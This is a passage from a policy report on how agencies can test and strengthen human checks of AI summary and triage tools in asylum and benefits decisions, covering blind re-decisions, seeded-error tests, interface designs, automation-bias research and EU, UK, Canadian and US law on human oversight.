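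### Blind re-decision and the Canadian example

In a blind re-decision, a second official decides the same case without seeing the tool's output or the first decision. For an asylum claim, that official would receive the transcript, the applicant's documents and the country notes. This prevents an error in the tool's summary from misleading both officials, though an error in the transcript still could.

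Two competent officials will sometimes disagree even without AI, so the agency would also have to re-decide cases handled without the tool as a baseline. If the two officials disagreed in 15% of those cases and in 20% of the cases with a summary, the extra five percentage points would need investigating. A third person would then compare the summary with the transcript in the disputed cases to check whether the tool had contributed.

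The nearest published example comes from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), which automates at least part of the approval for nine kinds of application, according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*. One of its tools handles work permits under International Experience Canada, a programme for young people from partner countries. The tool uses written rules rather than AI to identify routine applications and automatically approves their eligibility. An officer still assesses whether the applicant is admissible to Canada, including through security and criminal checks, and makes the final decision.

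IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* summarises an assessment of this tool by data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. They were satisfied with the tool's accuracy but warned that officers might apply the remaining checks less strictly if they knew it had approved an applicant's eligibility. IRCC replied that it would select a random sample of applications twice a week for full manual assessment by processing staff, partly to guard against over-reliance on the tool. It also kept the tool's rules out of the user manual to reduce automation bias. Analysts would produce QA statistics weekly for three months, then less often if the results met expectations.

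A blind re-decision needs random selection, a full human assessment, and staff who don't know the tool's finding. IRCC's sample meets the first two requirements, but IRCC did not specify whether the staff who assess it can see the finding. Hiding the finding on the screen might not be enough. If the sample contained only applications that the tool had approved, and staff knew this, they would know the finding before opening the file. Mixing the sampled applications into the ordinary manual queue would solve both problems.

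IRCC's other descriptions of its QA raise the same doubt. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), which covers two similar tools for work permit applications from inside Canada, describes a check on whether officers make the same positive eligibility findings as the tools. The department states that this "ensures that biases have not been introduced by the tools". Agreement cannot ensure this if officers already know the tool's result. In ordinary processing they do, because they receive a spreadsheet with the triage result for each application. IRCC trains them not to let the result influence their decisions. A blind check would measure whether this training works.

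IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* adds that the department routinely checks that its tools' results are consistent with those of applications given a full human review. This comparison is informative only if the fully reviewed applications include randomly chosen routine ones. Otherwise, it compares routine applications with the complex ones that the tool sends to officers.

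Canada's employment insurance scheme also samples cases that its software would let pass. A separate *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes random manual spot checks on claims for which no change in benefits is expected. A missed fact could most easily go unnoticed in these claims, since staff would otherwise have little reason to look at them.

The main drawback of blind re-decision is the time it takes. Reliably detecting a rise in disagreement from 15% to 20% would take about 900 cases in each group, or 1,800 second decisions. Based on the pilot's figures, reviewing a transcript without the tool takes about 72 minutes, so reading alone would take about 2,160 hours. That is more than a year's work for one person, not counting the time needed to weigh the evidence and write reasons. The same exercise would take far less time for routine work permits.

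The agency should also have the second official review the claim before it sends the decision, so that a disagreement can still help the applicant. That lengthens the wait for people in the sample. If the second official would have granted a claim that the first refused, the agency cannot ethically record the disagreement and still issue the refusal. Nor should it interview the applicant again just to improve the study, since the applicant could have to describe torture a second time for no personal benefit.

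### Seeded errors in test files

A seeded error is a known mistake placed in test material to see how often people find it. The food assistance and radiology experiments worked this way, and an agency could do the same with its own staff and type of file. It would take a closed case, remove or change the identifying details, and write a summary with one deliberate error, such as a missing threat or two arrests merged into one. Caseworkers would then decide the test case under their usual targets, with the full transcript available.

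This is the only method that measures the catch rate directly, because the agency knows where every error is. The agency can also calculate separate rates for wrong dates, distortions and omissions, since an average would hide the differences between them. Some caseworkers should get the same file with an accurate summary, and others should get it with no summary. Without those groups, the agency could not tell whether people missed the threat because of the summary or would have missed it anyway. It also could not tell how often they rejected correct summaries.

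QA reviewers can take the same test. If half of them read the faulty summary before the decision and half read only the transcript, the gap between their catch rates measures shared error. To estimate *q* for the formula, the agency should test them on errors that caseworkers have missed.

If an agency seeded 100 errors of one kind and caseworkers caught 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval would be about plus or minus 10 percentage points, or somewhat wider if each caseworker handled several files. But if every test file contained an error, caseworkers would soon start to look for it. To keep the share of faulty summaries at a realistic 20%, the agency would need to place the 100 errors among 500 files. Reviewing each transcript with a summary takes about 49 minutes, so the test would require roughly 400 hours of reading.

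Staff who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so the catch rate they achieve is best treated as an upper estimate of their rate in live work. Putting unmarked test files into the normal queue would reduce this effect but would involve some deception. A fair compromise is to tell caseworkers that test files will appear from time to time, without identifying them, and to promise not to use the results against individuals.

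Agencies should not plant errors in live asylum cases to test whether reviewers catch them. Even if an agency planned to remove each error before issuing the decision, it would be relying on the same kind of check whose reliability it was trying to measure, and a single failure could send someone back to persecution. Closed files also need care, because an unusual combination of village, occupation and injury can identify a person even after their name is removed. Composite cases, which combine details from several files, are safer.

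### Randomly assigned groups

An agency needs to assign a tool at random to measure its overall effect on decisions, including any benefits. The Home Office did not report doing this in the pilot, so the caseworkers with the tool may already have differed from those without it.

The agency can randomise cases or caseworkers. If it randomises cases, each caseworker has a summary for some claims and not for others, so differences in skill cancel out, but habits from one kind of case may carry over to the other. Randomising caseworkers avoids this but needs a larger sample. If each caseworker contributed 20 decisions, with a slight correlation (0.05) between them, each group would need about 3,040 decisions instead of 1,560. In both designs, the people who mark the decisions should not know which ones involved the tool.

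A trial of this size would be expensive if it relied only on overall quality scores. It would be more sensitive if specialists first listed the important facts in each transcript and markers then recorded whether the decision dealt with them. Markers would count an omitted threat directly, whereas it would change an overall score only slightly because that score also reflects dozens of other faults.

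Every asylum caseworker now has the summary tool, so the easiest time to run a trial has passed, but each major change to the tool creates another opportunity. If the department replaces the underlying model, it could first give the new version to randomly chosen caseworkers and compare their decisions with those of colleagues still using the old one. This would show whether the new version was better than the old one, but not whether either was better than no summary.

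A trial is easiest to justify while nobody knows which group will do better. That uncertainty is harder to claim once specialists are marking about a fifth of the summaries as failures, and the agency should decide in advance what result would make it stop the trial. It also has to decide what to tell applicants. The Home Office did not tell interviewees about the summary tool during the pilot, according to a freedom of information response that Illingworth quotes.

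## Changes to review that help people catch errors

An agency that can measure how many errors its caseworkers miss can also test ways to help them miss fewer. Researchers have tried several, mostly in short experiments on tasks much simpler than deciding an asylum claim. The results suggest which changes are worth testing in casework, but not how much they would help there.

### Reading the evidence before the AI's answer

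The simplest change is to have caseworkers read the transcript and record a provisional view before they open the summary, so that the summary can't shape their first reading. In the experiments described earlier, professionals who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion deferred to it much less, although the tasks also differed in other ways. No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of order alone on officials checking a summary of a case file.

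Answering before seeing the AI's advice only partly protects people from its errors. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment in which about 400 American online workers answered hard reasoning questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from a language model and could then change their answers. Half of the advice was wrong. When wrong advice contradicted their first answer, participants with no other safeguard followed it 56% of the time. Some were replacing one wrong answer with another, because only 36% of first answers were right. A first answer protects people mainly when they know enough to get it right, as a caseworker who has read the whole transcript should.

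Committing to a view can also make people resist good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident participants were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after the researchers adjusted for which answers were right. A caseworker who has written "not credible" might dismiss a summary that points to a passage they misread. The agency could instead ask caseworkers to list the important facts with page numbers, since adding a missed fact to a list is probably easier than reversing a verdict.

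The main drawback is the extra time. The Home Office offers its summary to help caseworkers get oriented, and a caseworker who opens it only after a full reading loses that benefit.

Withholding part of the output is a possible compromise. One group in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* received the AI's reasoning without its answer, which they had to work out themselves. On the law school questions, they rejected 63% of wrong advice, compared with 44% in the group that saw the answer. They also accepted less of the correct advice (58% against 66%), though this difference could be due to chance. On a second task, estimating quantities, the time they spent on the advice nearly doubled relative to the time spent on their first answer.

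An asylum tool could do something similar by listing topics and page numbers, such as "threats: pages 14 and 31", without stating what the applicant said there. The caseworker could use the list to find passages but would have to read them to learn what the applicant said. They would still need to read the full transcript, because the list could leave out a passage.

### Prompts, warnings and displayed uncertainty

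Some designs interrupt users with a question before they can accept the AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which asking people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, people found the most effective designs frustrating. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the British public sector, warns of the same trade-off.

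Recent results are less encouraging. Ghosh and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. People who examined assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from the control group.

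The paper concludes that the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing over-reliance. But in its statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, people given this prompt had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly. Participants also rated the other prompt as more helpful, so their opinions are a poor guide to which one works. This evidence does not justify adding such questions to every case an agency handles.

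Prompts may work better when they fit the task closely. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research by Li and colleagues in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), however, reflective questions did little to change how much people relied on the AI.

A one-sentence reminder to verify the advice, shown after each piece of advice, worked surprisingly well in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. On the law school questions, participants who saw it rejected more of the wrong advice than those who didn't (56% against 44%) and accepted slightly more of the correct advice (71% against 66%), with little extra time. It brought no clear overall improvement on the estimation task. Participants saw the reminder only a few times, and a caseworker who saw it on every summary might soon stop noticing it.

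Showing uncertainty in summaries has a more basic limitation. Another group in the same experiment saw words highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%. These participants rejected 62% of wrong advice but accepted only 52% of correct advice, although the drop in acceptance could be due to chance. Their confidence also rose more after wrong decisions to follow or reject the advice than after correct ones. *Engaging with AI*, however, reports that displaying a confidence level helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong.

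The model's probability for a word indicates how predictable the wording is, not whether the transcript supports the claim. If the summary omits a threat, there are no words to highlight. Displaying uncertainty could even make omissions harder to catch, if caseworkers took an unmarked summary to be complete.

### Links to the source and explanations

Checking a summary is quicker when each statement links to the passage behind it. The British pilot's summaries had no such links. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes a study in which 20 people were given medical notes with AI summaries and asked questions about them. In the linked version, hovering over a phrase highlighted the matching passage in the note.

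Some of the summaries contained errors the model had made. On questions about these, readers answered 70% correctly with links and 12.5% without. Readers with links were also faster, taking 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. On questions about summaries that experts had verified, readers answered 90% correctly with links and 75% without, but this difference could be due to chance.

The effect would probably be smaller in asylum casework. The questions directed readers to the faulty part of the summary, but a caseworker doesn't know which sentence to doubt. A typical note had only 300 words, so readers could find a passage quickly once they knew to look. The links came from a language model, and experts judged 129 of 159 completely correct. A caseworker might trust a false statement more if it has a link, even if the link leads to the wrong passage.

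*Traceable Text* also describes a feature that could help people find omissions. Readers can hold down a key to highlight every passage in the source that the summary covers, which leaves the omitted passages unhighlighted. Kambhamettu and colleagues did not test whether this helps people find important omissions, and most of a long transcript would probably be unhighlighted. It would still show caseworkers where to look for omissions, which links from summary sentences to the source cannot do.

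Links to sources can help people catch an AI's errors, but people often don't open them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI. Adding links to web pages reduced agreement with the AI's wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with its correct ones from 67% to 73%. People clicked on a source only about 28% of the time. When the AI's answer was wrong, links added about 30 seconds to the average of 53 seconds that people spent on a question.

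More detailed links don't necessarily change what people do either. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit AI-written text about scientific papers. Their software listed each claim in the AI's answers with its evidence, marked unsupported claims and showed claims from the papers the answers had left out. Participants trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary source links, but they kept about as much of its text (75% against 73%) and found the software harder to use.

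Both versions had links, so the result does not show that links are useless. The study also counted changed words, so it could not distinguish a corrected error from a stylistic edit. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a safeguard by whether it makes caseworkers more sceptical, because they also need time to act on their doubts.

Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, adding an explanation without links raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Participants did better when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself. For example, one answer said that most South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation included population figures showing otherwise.

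An explanation is most likely to help when it makes an error easier to see, which may help to reconcile two papers. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help people with AI advice to outperform both the AI and people working alone, while *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports a benefit. For someone checking an interview summary, the relevant passage in the transcript is probably more useful than a model-generated justification of the summary.

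### Training and accountability

The most relevant result on training dates from 2000. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick trained some participants to recognise automation bias and the errors it causes. This reduced errors of commission but not of omission. If the same holds for asylum summaries, general training would help caseworkers catch wrong dates but not missing threats.

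Training on a particular tool's failures might work better because people would know where to look. If specialists found that the tool often merged separate arrests or dropped events that applicants mentioned late in an interview, caseworkers could practise on summaries with those faults. Zerilli and colleagues cite early evidence from simulated trials that warning judges about the low accuracy of risk assessment tools counteracts some automation bias. Nobody appears to have tested failure-specific training on asylum caseworkers. An agency would have to repeat the training often because staff turnover is high and each new version of the tool may fail differently.

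The evidence on accountability is mixed. In an experiment with airline-style flight scenarios, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect from varying how strongly they held pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this result does not show that an agency can create the feeling with a new rule. Zerilli and colleagues, however, conclude that incentives, including accountability, seem to counteract some automation bias.

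What the agency holds people accountable for probably matters too. If caseworkers are responsible for accuracy but their manager mainly measures how many decisions they make, they have a reason to worry about mistakes but no extra time to find them.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected signals that had not been there. A caseworker could therefore sincerely confirm that the summary matched the transcript without having checked the relevant passage, so even an honest signed declaration is weak evidence of a check.

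### When a second reader adds little

Skitka and colleagues also found that two people caught no more automation errors than one. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to flag, and as likely to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Crew members use the same automated system and have the same reasons to trust it, and each may assume that the other is checking.

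Later work on AI gives no strong reason to expect otherwise. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals using AI to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups' decisions were fairer on one measure, which compares accuracy across categories of defendants. But another paper by the same researchers, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, notes that groups do not always use AI appropriately. Neither paper concerns two officials checking a summary against its source.

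A second caseworker who reads the same summary and the first caseworker's draft would add little. They would probably add more by reading the transcript without seeing the summary or the draft, but that takes longer. The summary saved about a third of the reading time in the Home Office pilot, so independent second readings of a third of claims would use up all the time saved. An agency that wants to keep some of that time has to choose carefully which cases get a second reading.

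### Checking as a job

Most experiments last less than an hour, so they don't show how people cope with checking AI output every week. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops in which 12 people experienced in marking student work had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 answers. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves, which they found slow and frustrating. Some felt useless or bored.

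The researchers treat this as a misunderstanding of the role, since participants were supposed to oversee the AI, not repeat its work. Asylum caseworkers, however, must assess the evidence themselves. They may read too little if the agency describes their job as approving a summary, and the tool may feel like extra work if they are expected to both assess the claim and proofread the summary. The agency should make clear that assessing the claim comes first, and allow time for both tasks if it wants both.

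The participants' designs suggest how to convey this in software. Two of the four groups left out accept and reject buttons for individual answers so that people would not feel they had to mark every one. In asylum work, an "approve summary" button could encourage caseworkers to treat approval as the goal.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-month study of eight university tutors. The tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on the assistant's behaviour. They had enough freedom and found the workload manageable, but one described the work as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". It was repetitive, and the tutors could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

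After two months, the researchers changed the software. The tutors liked being able to choose which conversations to review and to share interesting ones with colleagues. They also received feedback on their comments and wanted it more often. The researchers once adjusted the assistant based on the tutors' comments, but doubts remained about whether the work mattered.

An agency could let QA reviewers spend some of their effort following up patterns that interest them, while they also review the random sample the agency needs to estimate its error rate.

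The tutors' doubts may also help explain why caseworkers sent so few reports to the Home Office's inbox for faulty summaries, since a caseworker who reports an error and never hears what happened has little reason to report another.

The tutors gave contradictory comments about what the assistant should do and asked for a common standard. Better software could not resolve these disagreements, and the researchers argue that someone in authority has to set the standard. In asylum work, someone also has to decide which omissions count as errors. Otherwise one specialist will fail a summary for leaving out a brother's arrest and another will pass it.

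Both studies were small, and neither measured whether better working conditions or more satisfying work led people to catch more errors. Their findings are still a good reason to ask caseworkers what prevents them from checking.

### A redesigned asylum procedure

The following procedure combines the more promising changes. No agency is known to have tested it as a whole.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
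|---|---|---|
| 1. Index | The caseworker opens the transcript with a list of topics and page numbers. The summary stays closed. | Some evidence that withholding the answer helps people reject wrong advice; the index itself is reasoning |
| 2. Own list | The caseworker reads the transcript and lists the important facts with page numbers. | Indirect evidence on the order of work; using a list instead of a verdict is reasoning |
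| 3. Comparison | The summary opens with links to the transcript. The software shades passages that neither the summary nor the list cites. | Evidence that links help people resolve false statements; the shading is reasoning |
| 4. Record | The caseworker marks any errors in the summary and any changes to the list. Accepting the summary takes as much explanation as correcting it. | Reasoning |
| 5. Extra check | In selected cases, a colleague reads the transcript without the summary or the draft before the letter goes out. | Evidence that simply adding a person is not enough; independent reading is reasoning |
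| 6. Feedback | Developers receive confirmed errors, and caseworkers hear what changed. | Evidence from the tutors that reviewers want this; its effect on errors is reasoning |

Suppose an applicant describes a 2016 arrest on page 14 of the transcript and a later threat to her brother on page 31. The summary dates the arrest to 2019 and omits the threat. Because the caseworker has already listed both facts, they notice the different year and can follow the link back to page 14. They also notice that the threat is missing and record an omission. If they had skimmed page 31 and missed the threat, the shading would give them a second chance to find it.

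The log keeps the summary, the record of its use, and the caseworker's list from before and after the comparison. QA reviewers can then see whether the summary led the caseworker to correct an error or to make one. If the caseworker had changed 2016 to 2019 after reading the summary, the log would show it.

The extra check covers every claim in which the caseworker removed or changed an important fact after opening the summary, plus a random sample of all claims, including those the caseworker intends to grant. The sample is necessary because a caseworker who missed the threat at every step would leave no change in the log. If the colleague doing the check finds a material fact that the decision ignores, the caseworker must reconsider the claim before sending the letter.

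This procedure would use up most or all of the time saved. If listing and comparing facts added 10 minutes to the pilot's 72-minute reading, and a colleague independently read 5% of transcripts, the average would be about 86 minutes per case. The index and links might recover some of that time, but an agency should not count on this when setting targets. It could first try the procedure in a few units, using test files with planted errors, and drop any step that takes time without increasing the share of errors caught.

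For a benefits tool that applies fixed rules, such as Avola, the order would be slightly different. The caseworker would first see the income, address and household details that the software is about to use, and check them against the claimant's documents. The software's advice would appear only afterwards. This would guard against the software applying the law correctly to outdated information, but it would not reveal a mistake in the rules.

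In both settings, someone has to sort the errors before they reach the developers. A QA reviewer could check the summary and the caseworker's list to see whether the tool, the caseworker or both had missed the threat. A named official would decide disputed cases so that developers do not receive contradictory instructions.

Developers could then add an anonymised version of each confirmed tool error to a set of test files and run every new version of the tool on them before release. They would also need to test each version on new, randomly chosen interviews, because a change that makes the tool include threats to relatives could make it omit something else.

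## What the law requires of the human check

No law requires an agency to adopt a procedure like this. Legal rules on AI-assisted decisions mostly concern how much a human must contribute for a decision to count as human. Lawmakers have written much less about whether the agency must show that the human catches mistakes.

### Solely automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and a law that authorises such decisions and protects the people affected. Article 22 does not apply if a human takes a real part in the decision, so an agency has an incentive to claim that a human did.

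In guidelines they revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities say that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The agency has to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR. The guidelines call for a record of the degree and stage of human involvement, but not of how many errors the reviewer catches.

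The Court of Justice of the European Union made Article 22 harder to avoid in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A rejected loan applicant asked how it had calculated their score, but SCHUFA disclosed only its general method. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender could not.

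A benefits agency whose caseworkers almost always follow a risk score could therefore struggle to argue that their signatures take its decisions outside Article 22. But caseworkers may also agree with the score often because it is usually right, and the court did not say how a judge should distinguish careful agreement from deference.

The *SCHUFA* judgment fits summaries less well than scores, because a score points towards an outcome, while a summary affects which facts the caseworker weighs. A lawyer could argue that a caseworker who never opens the transcript draws strongly on the summary, but the court did not decide that question.

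The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states left the change out.

### The AI Act's postponed oversight rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls "automation bias", and disregard or reverse its output. Agencies that use a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

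The Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping authorities to examine asylum applications and assess eligibility for public benefits. A listed tool can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. The Act's introductory text gives indexing, searching and text processing as examples of preparatory work. A supplier might argue from these examples that a summary tool is exempt, but that argument seems weak if the tool can omit the central threat in an asylum claim. It would be stronger for an index that only lists page numbers.

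Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since training people to recognise it did not reduce errors of omission in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues. The word "effectively" could be read as requiring more. Suppliers must also test high-risk systems against measures they define in advance, and a strict regulator might expect those tests to check whether users notice bad output. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that users must catch, and suppliers assess their own compliance for most listed uses, including asylum and benefits.

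None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses. The delay covers both the agencies that use these systems and the suppliers, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Agencies must already support their staff's understanding of AI. The Act's original text gave systems that public authorities were already using until August 2030 to comply.

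Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management for suppliers. A system that follows the standards will be presumed to comply with the law, so their wording may largely determine what effective oversight means in practice.

### Meaningful involvement in British data protection law

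The AI Act does not bind the Home Office, and Britain has loosened its own version of Article 22 of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with provisions that have been in force since February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Agencies can now make many such decisions if they tell the person and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

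Stricter limits remain where a decision relies on sensitive data such as religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Asylum interviews often contain such data, so it still matters whether a caseworker's involvement is meaningful. The 2025 Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires agencies to consider how far a decision was reached through profiling and lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

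The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already set out its view in *Guidance on AI and data protection*, written under the earlier law. Reviewers should weigh the AI's recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to reject it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This puts some pressure on the agency to collect evidence of genuine assessment. However, a caseworker's involvement could be meaningful even when the check fails, because they could genuinely assess everything in front of them and still miss the threat that the summary left out.

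### Canadian and American rules for agencies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making deals with quality assurance directly. It binds most federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A department first rates a system's impact on a four-level scale. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

The directive's quality assurance rules require departments to test a system for unintended bias before launch, monitor its outcomes on a schedule, and train their staff. For all but the lowest impact level, departments must also obtain a peer review. The peer review of IRCC's work permit tool, for example, warned that officers might apply later checks less strictly. But because the monitoring duty concerns the system's outcomes, a department could meet it without finding out how often officers catch a mistake.

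In the United States, the main federal rules are in a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a noncompliant system unless they grant a waiver or obtain an extension.

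The memorandum also requires agencies to train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI. An agency could satisfy this with an online quiz, but testing whether operators catch deliberately inserted errors would fit the wording at least as well.

The definition limits how many tools these practices cover. Caputo cites a federal inventory in which agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them (12%) as high-impact. An agency could leave out a summary tool by arguing that the official's own reading of the file is the principal basis for the decision, but that assumption needs testing. The memorandum also doesn't bind state and county agencies, which run food assistance and child protection.

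### The public-law case against the asylum tools

UK public law applies whether or not a decision counts as automated. Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, set out how it might apply to the Home Office's tools in a legal opinion for Open Rights Group. They worked from public information and signed the opinion in February 2026, two months before the summary tool went live.

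Their first argument concerns the duty of inquiry, often called the *Tameside* duty after a 1976 case. A public body must take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs for a decision, including a decision to adopt a tool. The barristers consider the duty more demanding here because asylum involves fundamental rights. They argue that the Home Office risks breaching it unless it measures both tools' error rates, any bias and their effect on the quality of decisions. They say it should also compare the tools with alternatives and keep monitoring them after launch.

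This duty could come closer than any other rule discussed here to requiring proof that human review works, because the department can't know how the tools affect decisions without knowing what caseworkers do with faulty output. But courts usually let a public body choose how it investigates, as long as the choice is rational. The Home Office could point to its pilot and its live sampling of summaries. Its position on policy search is weaker, because it has published no error rate for that tool and has stopped the expert testing.

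The second argument concerns individual decisions. A caseworker must consider all the material evidence, and the barristers argue that it isn't enough for an AI tool to have processed it. They accept that a caseworker can use the summary as an aid while properly considering the whole transcript. But if the caseworker relies on a summary that left out a threat, the refusal may be unlawful because it ignored relevant evidence. A false date in the summary could similarly lead to a material error of fact. These arguments depend on what happened in the particular case, so a general rule that caseworkers read everything would not defeat them.

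The barristers also argue that fairness entitles applicants to know whether and how the Home Office is using AI on their claim, and to see the output. They think the current secrecy is likely to be unlawful. The argument is strongest for interview summaries, because applicants know what they said and could correct mistakes. The Home Office might reply that it doesn't normally disclose caseworkers' notes, and that the refusal letter tells applicants what they need to contest. But applicants can't tell from a letter that a summary omitted something, and caseworkers' notes don't come from a tool with a known failure rate. A court that required disclosure would probably be going further than courts have before, though the barristers have a good practical case for it.

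Based on their understanding of how caseworkers use the tools, they do not think the Home Office is unlawfully delegating decisions to software or fettering its discretion. Fettering would mean following a policy or a tool's output so rigidly that caseworkers no longer exercised judgement. They add that their conclusion could change if caseworkers turned out to use the tools differently.

Human rights law leads to a similar position. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a rigorous assessment of whether someone faces torture or ill-treatment on return. The barristers conclude that leaving the decision to AI would breach this duty, but that using AI with human review and adequate safeguards, including a robust appeals process, would not necessarily breach it.

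The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* calls for meaningful human control and for people to validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. Open Rights Group found no effort to bring the asylum tools into line with it, but the barristers think the department probably has no direct legal duty to follow the Playbook as a whole. However, a public body must normally follow its own policy unless it has a good reason not to, and this would apply to a specific Home Office policy on AI in asylum decisions. Publishing detailed instructions for caseworkers would therefore give applicants a policy to enforce, which may make the department less willing to publish them.

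### The Home Office's answer and the courts

Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* reports that a Home Office spokesperson responded to the opinion by saying that "AI will not decide asylum claims" and that trained officials would. The department had said in an earlier freedom of information response, quoted in Open Rights Group's opinion, that it would not tell applicants about the summary tool because the tool was only an additional aid and caseworkers still had to review the full transcript. In April 2026, Norris said in a Home Office written answer that the department did not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this.

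The requirement to review the transcript partly answers the barristers, who wrote that they could see no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the source material. If caseworkers comply, most of the argument about ignored evidence no longer applies. But the department's reply concerns who makes the decision, which the barristers did not dispute, and does not address their arguments about inquiry and fairness.

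The barristers could not tell whether the Home Office had properly considered the tools' effects on different groups, because it had not published its equality assessment. The department has a more direct answer on this point, because it told Parliament in April that it had carried out equality and data protection assessments before the pilots. Open Rights Group reports that the department has released the data protection assessments only in redacted form, so outsiders still cannot fully judge them.

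No court appears to have ruled on whether either tool is lawful. According to Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, the opinion opens the way to challenges by applicants who believe the department used AI on their claims. They would find that hard to prove without access to the summaries, and an ordinary asylum appeal can succeed without anyone examining the software. A judicial review of the department's general practice would be more likely to lead to a ruling.

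The closest British precedent is *Bridges* (2020), about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. Officers checked each match before acting on it. The Court of Appeal accepted that this was an important safeguard, but held that it did not satisfy the force's equality duty, partly because people also make mistakes. The court said the force should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The judgment concerned discrimination, not accuracy in general, and equality law has exceptions for immigration. It still shows that a British court might not accept a human check as a substitute for testing the tool.

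### Ben Green's criticism of human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. The policies restrict solely automated decisions, emphasise human discretion or require meaningful human input. Green argues that they rely on people to judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably.

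Green's second objection is that such policies can make matters worse. An agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, then blame that official when something goes wrong, while the supplier and the managers who chose the tool escape responsibility. The asylum tools carry this risk as long as it is unknown how often caseworkers catch the tools' errors.

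He proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the justification before the agency could adopt the tool.

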